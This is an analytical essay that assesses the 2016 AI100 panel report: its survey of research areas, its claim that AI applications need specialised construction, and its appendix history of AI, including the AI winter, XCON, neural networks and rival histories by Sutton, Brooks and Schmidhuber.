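In large-scale machine learning, the panel described efforts to design algorithms that read a huge data set only once, or read only part of it. The panel was right to put this area first, but it treated size mainly as an engineering problem and did not suggest that more data might give a system new abilities. That later happened in language processing. The panel classed language processing as a form of machine perception, which suits speech recognition but not a system that writes essays and programs. It correctly expected research to move from handling "stylized requests" to holding conversations.

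Collaborative systems were meant to combine the strengths of people and machines, using formal models of collaboration. Much of this is now done with general-purpose language models instead. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, describes giving a few sentences of instructions to one AI agent, which divided the work among other agents, produced a set of researched charts and corrected a mistake in Mollick's arithmetic.

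Crowdsourcing has mattered most as a source of training data, as the panel already recognised. Online workers labelled ImageNet, and developers later used people's ratings of answers to train chatbots. In algorithmic game theory, which studies systems whose participants have conflicting interests, the panel had noted rapid progress in poker. Programs went on to beat leading professionals at the two-player game in 2017 and at the six-player game in 2019.

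The Internet of Things connects household appliances, vehicles and other devices so that they can share data. Many of these devices used incompatible communication protocols, and the panel hoped AI would help with this. For home devices, manufacturers instead tackled the problem by agreeing on a common standard, Matter, in 2022.

Neuromorphic computing imitates biological neural networks in hardware, often by placing memory and processing together instead of moving data between them. The panel said the field had produced no "big wins" but thought a larger wave of AI might come once neural networks could run on neuromorphic chips. That wave came without such chips, and developers still train the largest models on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, although Intel built a neuromorphic research system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons in 2024. According to Constantin,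 the 2026 panel found that Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, accounted for more than 15% of US stock market gains in 2025.

### The belief in specialised systems

The executive summary of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence report says that each application "typically requires years of specialized research and careful, unique construction". The panel dropped "typically" when it repeated the claim in the margin and in the overview. Grosz and Stone repeated the stronger version in 2018 and added that a general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They argued that driving a car and folding laundry make very different demands on reasoning and so need very different algorithms.

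This was a mostly fair description of 2016, since AlphaGo could not play chess or drive a car. But there were already signs that systems could share more than the panel suggested. Researchers regularly adapted networks trained on ImageNet to other visual tasks, using much less data. In 2015 DeepMind had used the same network design and learning algorithm for 49 Atari games, although it trained a separate copy for each. By the time Grosz and Stone published their article, OpenAI had released the first of its GPT language models, which learned from a large collection of books and then needed only small changes for a dozen language tasks.

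Their argument assumed that tasks with different demands need separate methods. A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and to do that well it has to pick up grammar, facts, programming and some mathematics. One training objective can therefore produce many skills. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured how performance improves with size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When data and computing power are plentiful, the prediction loss *L* falls with the number of weights *N* roughly as

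$$L \propto N^{-0.076}$$

so a model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower. The formula does not say which new abilities a lower loss will bring.

The 2021 panel knew about this pattern but still thought that robust generalisation would probably require combining symbolic and probabilistic reasoning. It also noted that nobody had yet built a system that could propose an interesting new mathematical conjecture and prove it in a way people understand. The 2026 panel gave scaling the main credit and listed mathematics and software development among the fields once believed beyond AI's reach that it was already transforming.

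Results from 2026 bear this out. Stanford HAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year. It also cautions, in the technical chapter of its *AI Index Report 2026*, that the reliability of benchmarks is increasingly in question. Mathematics provides evidence that does not depend on benchmarks. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had settled this decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) described general-purpose models designing proteins that showed evidence of binding to their targets in laboratory tests.

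Some AI work is still specialised. Specialised biology models helped OpenAI supply sequences and choose candidates, and the software that drives a robotaxi still cannot fold laundry. Scaling also has limits. Constantin reports that the 2026 panel thinks developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that computing power for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Even so, the claim that each application needs years of its own research no longer holds, because a user can now give one model a new kind of task in a few sentences.

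The best defence of the 2016 panel is that it meant its survey to describe current research, not to predict it. This works for the list of eleven areas, which came with an explicit warning about how attention shifts. It works less well for the panel's belief in specialised systems, because the panel used that belief to forecast growth in "similarly targeted applications" and headed the overview's summary of research "What's next for AI research?"

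## What history of AI does the appendix tell, and how sound is it?

In the appendix, the panel described a promising start in the 1950s, a long failure to produce anything practical, an "AI winter" in the 1980s, and a recovery built on robots and data. Most of the facts are right, but the explanation of the winter is weaker. It relies on one panel member's views and on a claim of practical failure that the panel's main source contradicts. The panel also left out neural networks after the 1950s, although they drove much of the progress described in its survey.

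### Sources and viewpoint

The panel began AI100's *A Short History of AI* by saying that it had relied mainly on Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, which also supplied its definition of AI. It did not claim that the history was complete or balanced. It also noted that it was writing from the viewpoint of 2016, when most researchers favoured data-intensive methods, and warned that these methods had not yet solved every problem.

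Nilsson called himself an "insider" who had taken part in the field for fifty years, and he had worked on Shakey, one of the robots in the story, so he was not a neutral observer.

### From Bayes to the Perceptron

The panel dated the official birth of AI to a workshop that John McCarthy organised at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The workshop's goal was to find ways of making machines simulate aspects of intelligence. McCarthy is credited with first using the term "artificial intelligence" in the workshop proposal, which he wrote in August 1955 with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon.

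Bender (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the proposal was also a request for money. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), published in Communications of the ACM, and calls AI an "intellectual brand" invented to win funding for the workshop. The panel thought the aim of simulating intelligence had driven the field ever since, but in *AI History Project*, an outline of a planned book, Haigh finds very little continuity in the technologies and research questions called AI.

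The panel acknowledged that many of the ideas were older than the name "artificial intelligence". Thomas Bayes worked out how to reason about probabilities in the eighteenth century, and George Boole showed in the nineteenth that people could do logic systematically, much like solving equations. Statisticians then developed rigorous ways to draw conclusions from data. Charles Babbage had imagined a machine that carried out sequences of instructions, and engineers had built electronic computers by the 1950s. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built simple robots, including Elsie, which steered towards moderate light and away from both glare and darkness, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History*. Alan Turing developed a formal model of computing and wrote an essay on how machines might learn and how to test a machine's intelligence, but he lacked the hardware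 to try these ideas out.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon then wrote the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in formal logic and eventually proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Their General Problem Solver used a broader method. It compared its current position with the goal, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it.

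Oliver Selfridge worked on recognising printed characters, using many small detectors that each responded to one feature, such as a horizontal bar. Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved by playing against itself. At SRI International, a research institute in California, the wheeled robot Shakey modelled its surroundings, planned a route through the model, and followed that route at about two metres an hour.

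Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron was an early neural network. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes the hardware version as a 400-pixel camera linked to eight outputs through a layer of 512 adjustable weights. Edward Feigenbaum promoted expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The first, DENDRAL, worked out the structure of chemical compounds.

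The panel's statement that work on natural language had started "by the late sixties" is misleading. Researchers had been working on machine translation since the 1950s, and by 1966 an official report had led American funders to stop paying for it.

### How heuristic search works

Newell and Simon's main contribution, according to the panel, was heuristic search. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding which possibility to try next. Nilsson and two colleagues at SRI developed a well-known version for Shakey, called A* (pronounced "A star"). It gives each position *n* the score

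$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g* is the number of steps taken to get there and *h* is an estimate of the number still to go. The program always continues from the position with the lowest score.

Suppose a robot is on a large, empty floor divided into squares. It can move one square north, south, east or west, and its goal is five squares to the east. Without a heuristic, its program explores squares in order of their distance from the start. It therefore explores all 41 squares at distances 0 to 4 (1 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 16) before it gets to any that are five steps away.

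A* can use the distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, as its estimate. The square to the east scores 1 + 4 = 5, and the other three neighbours score 1 + 6 = 7. The program keeps going east and explores only five squares, including the start, before it reaches the goal. If the goal is ten squares away, the program explores 181 squares without the heuristic and 10 with it.

Few problems have such a good heuristic. If a proof allows ten possible inferences at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and ten billion sequences of ten. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Haigh writes that AI researchers found many of their central problems were NP-complete or worse, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

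Nilsson discussed the combinatorial explosion in a chapter called "Speed Bumps", shortly before turning to the AI winter, but the panel left it out of its explanation. This is a serious gap, because the explosion is one of the main reasons programs that worked in small demonstrations failed on larger problems.

### Why did AI stall and recover?

The panel blamed the gap between theory and practice partly on researchers giving their systems too little direct access to physical signals and data. It also blamed their heavy reliance on true-or-false logic, which cannot express uncertainty. When interest and funding fell in the mid-1980s, researchers had to face these faults. They revived the field in the 1990s by building systems "from the ground up" and using statistical methods, helped by cheaper sensors, faster computers and the internet.

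For the first half of the recovery, the panel cited "Elephants Don't Play Chess", a 1990 article by Rodney Brooks, a panel member. Brooks objected to robots like Shakey, which had to finish a model and a plan before moving. He pointed to insects, which move fluently with tiny brains. He first gave his robots simple reactions, such as avoiding obstacles, and then added more complex behaviour, so each version could already do something in the real world. The approach reached the market through a company that Brooks founded with his students, which had put millions of robot vacuum cleaners into homes by the early 2000s.

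But the panel presented this view as settled history, even though its own members had disputed it. Oren Etzioni, who also sat on the panel, had replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He argued that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI, and that researchers could study complete agents more cheaply in software environments such as operating systems and databases. Nilsson's view was closer to Brooks's, and he spent part of a sabbatical in 1990 and 1991 in Brooks's laboratory, though he thought that reacting to perception was "doubtless not the whole story". Later progress has favoured Etzioni's view. The language models behind the current boom learned mostly from text, without a body, and many of the agents built on them work entirely in software.

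The panel's account of statistics was sounder. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 patients have an illness, and that a certain symptom appears in 9 of them and in 100 of the healthy patients. Only 9 of the 109 people with the symptom are ill, or about 8%. A rule that the symptom means the illness would be wrong for the other 100. Some expert systems did attach degrees of confidence to their conclusions, but Haigh says they calculated these from arbitrarily assigned rules.

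Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a better method, Bayesian networks, in the 1980s. They link beliefs to one another and to observations, and update all the probabilities as new evidence arrives. Although they were probably the most direct answer to the problem the panel described, the appendix does not mention Pearl.

Speech recognition provides even stronger support for the panel's point about data. In the 1970s a group at IBM stopped trying to write down the rules of English and instead calculated how likely one word was to follow another. Long before the web, the group took much of its training text from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words. IBM did not consider this work AI, so the method that revived the field developed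 partly outside it, during the years when AI was supposedly failing.

### Had AI produced nothing practical?

The panel wrote that by the 1980s AI "still could boast no significant practical successes". The expert system XCON makes this hard to accept. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to turn customers' orders for its VAX computers into lists of compatible parts. In Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh writes that the first version had 480 rules. XCON cut months from delivery times by replacing a long process of review and testing. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

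That was the company's own figure, and the system was expensive to run. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. But even at $200,000 each, they would have cost less than $12 million a year.

Nilsson did not share the panel's verdict either. In the chapter *Boomtimes*, he described the years from about 1975 to 1985 as a boom whose accomplishments were "many and important". The panel may have meant only that AI had little to show at the start of the 1980s. Haigh partly supports this reading, since he says that AI's first few decades produced no technology with clear commercial potential. But the panel used its verdict to explain a decline in the mid-1980s, when XCON was already the standard example in textbooks and magazines.

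XCON's success also suggests different causes for the winter. According to Haigh, other companies bought expert-system software and found that they needed scarce, highly paid specialists to maintain it. Governments had also paid for promises that researchers could not keep. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, abandoned its self-driving land vehicle project at the end of 1987, and Japan gave up its Fifth Generation computer project in 1992. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the crash to expert systems' reliance on special machines that could not compete with cheap desktop computers.

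These explanations are compatible. They have little to do with a lack of physical sensors, but they fit the other half of the panel's diagnosis, because a system that learned from data would not have needed people to keep rewriting its rules.

The panel's dates are also slightly off. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell to its lowest point around 1999, and Haigh says it did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The "resurgence in the nineties" was therefore a change in research methods, and AI's popularity recovered much later.

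Some people had anticipated the AI winter. In 1984, at the annual meeting of the main American AI society, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which every start-up failed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people already called this scenario the "AI Winter".

### What the panel left out

Many histories describe an earlier winter in the 1970s and blame two official reports. The first came in 1966 from ALPAC, a committee that American government agencies had set up to assess machine translation. The mathematician James Lighthill wrote the second in 1973 for Britain's Science Research Council. He supported industrial automation and research on the brain, but opposed funding a science of machine intelligence to unite them. The panel mentioned neither report and described no winter before the 1980s.

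Haigh argues that this first winter never happened. If he is right, the panel's account is more accurate for leaving it out. He points to membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM itself grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

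These figures measure interest rather than funding, and funders did put pressure on the leading laboratories. In 1975 a DARPA official warned researchers, including Nilsson, that the agency's new director wanted practical military results after more than $50 million of basic research. But Nilsson thought the promise of applications had sustained overall funding, so he and Haigh largely agree that there was no general collapse.

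The treatment of neural networks is harder to defend. The panel wrote that the Perceptron became the basis of the field and then said nothing more about it. Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. For example, a single unit in such a network cannot respond when exactly one of two inputs is on and stay off otherwise. Each input's weight would have to exceed the unit's threshold, but their sum could not. This is possible only if the threshold is negative, and then the unit would also respond when both inputs were off.

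Adding layers removes this limit, but researchers needed a way to train them. In 1983 Elaine Rich wrote in a leading textbook that attempts to learn from random networks had not "met with any degree of success". Three years later, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential article on training multilayer networks by backpropagation. Bell Labs used neural networks to read handwritten digits, and from 1996 commercial machines used the lab's technology to read cheques. In 2012 a network by Hinton and two students won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin and set off the boom that was under way when the panel wrote its report.

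Nilsson covered the 1980s revival of neural networks in the same chapter as Brooks's robots and the debates over logic and uncertainty. The panel included those other subjects but left out the revival, so a newcomer who turns from the survey to the appendix cannot find out where deep learning came from.

### Rival histories

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a leading researcher on reinforcement learning, explained the same seventy years by the falling cost of computing. He argued that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, gained a short-term advantage, and then lost to general methods that could use more computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997, for instance, a program that relied on massive search beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess.

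Sutton and the panel agree that hand-written knowledge was a dead end, but Sutton does not count search among the failures. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that benefit most from more computing power. His theory explains well why expert systems were weak, and why Cyc was too. Cyc is a project begun in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge, and its developers have now entered about 30 million rules without achieving general intelligence. The theory explains less about why funding collapsed when it did.

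Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in an image, so the networks did not have to learn this. People also choose the training data and label it. He thought Sutton had overlooked this human work, which had only shifted to different tasks, as well as the money and energy required. The success of scaling since 2019 has mostly supported Sutton on performance, but Brooks was right that the largest models would cost more than most universities could afford.

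Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Switzerland developed several kinds of neural network, starts the story centuries earlier. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) begins the mathematical background with the chain rule of 1676, the calculus rule behind backpropagation. He dates the first neural networks to about 1800 and the first working deep learning algorithms to 1965. He also considers modern AI closer to cybernetics, the older study of control and feedback in animals and machines, than to the expert systems and logic programs traditionally called AI.

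The early dates depend on generous definitions. The "networks" of 1800 were what statisticians call linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Schmidhuber also has a personal stake in who gets the credit. Still, his account corrects a bias in the appendix. The panel started with Dartmouth and followed the people who attended, so it mostly told the history of symbolic AI. It then had to explain present-day AI, which relies on methods that had largely developed elsewhere.

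A three-page appendix can't cover all of this, and it is reasonable to leave out Lighthill and the chain rule. But lack of space doesn't excuse the sentence about practical successes, which a few words about XCON would have corrected. The panel could also have said in the text that its account of the recovery followed Brooks and that others disagreed. Most readers would have found a sentence on the return of neural networks more useful than the one on Babbage.

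### Do neglected areas return?

The panel ended with a list of AI's traditional sub-areas: search and planning, knowledge representation and reasoning, machine learning, multi-agent systems, robotics, and machine perception, which included vision and language. It added social network analysis and crowdsourcing as products of the internet's growth. Some of these areas were "hotter" than others in 2016, but the panel said the rest might become popular again.

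Luc Steels, Ann Dooms and Remi van Trijp take a similar view in *History of Ideas in the Science of AI* (2026), which describes AI as a web of ideas that recombine and sometimes fade from view. They worry that the current concentration on a few methods could leave too little variety for ideas to keep recombining, according to a summary by their university, VUB (2026).

Mathematics is a good test of the panel's remark, because proving theorems by search was one of AI's first projects. In November 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaProof in *Nature*. The system writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check whether every step follows from the rules. As in AlphaGo, a neural network guides a tree search. Lean rejects any invalid steps, and the network learns from the proofs that succeed. The basic plan resembles the Logic Theorist's, except that AlphaProof learns its heuristic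 from experience. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Explicit search of this kind soon had competition from language models. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at that year's Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Formal logic is still useful for checking results, because a computer can catch a gap in a long proof that human readers might miss.

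The panel was right that an old area of AI could return, as formal proof has, though in a different role. Newell and Simon used logic to find proofs, whereas AlphaProof uses a learned model to propose the steps and logic to check them. The true-or-false logic that the panel blamed for AI's failures is well suited to checking proofs, because a proof is either valid or not.
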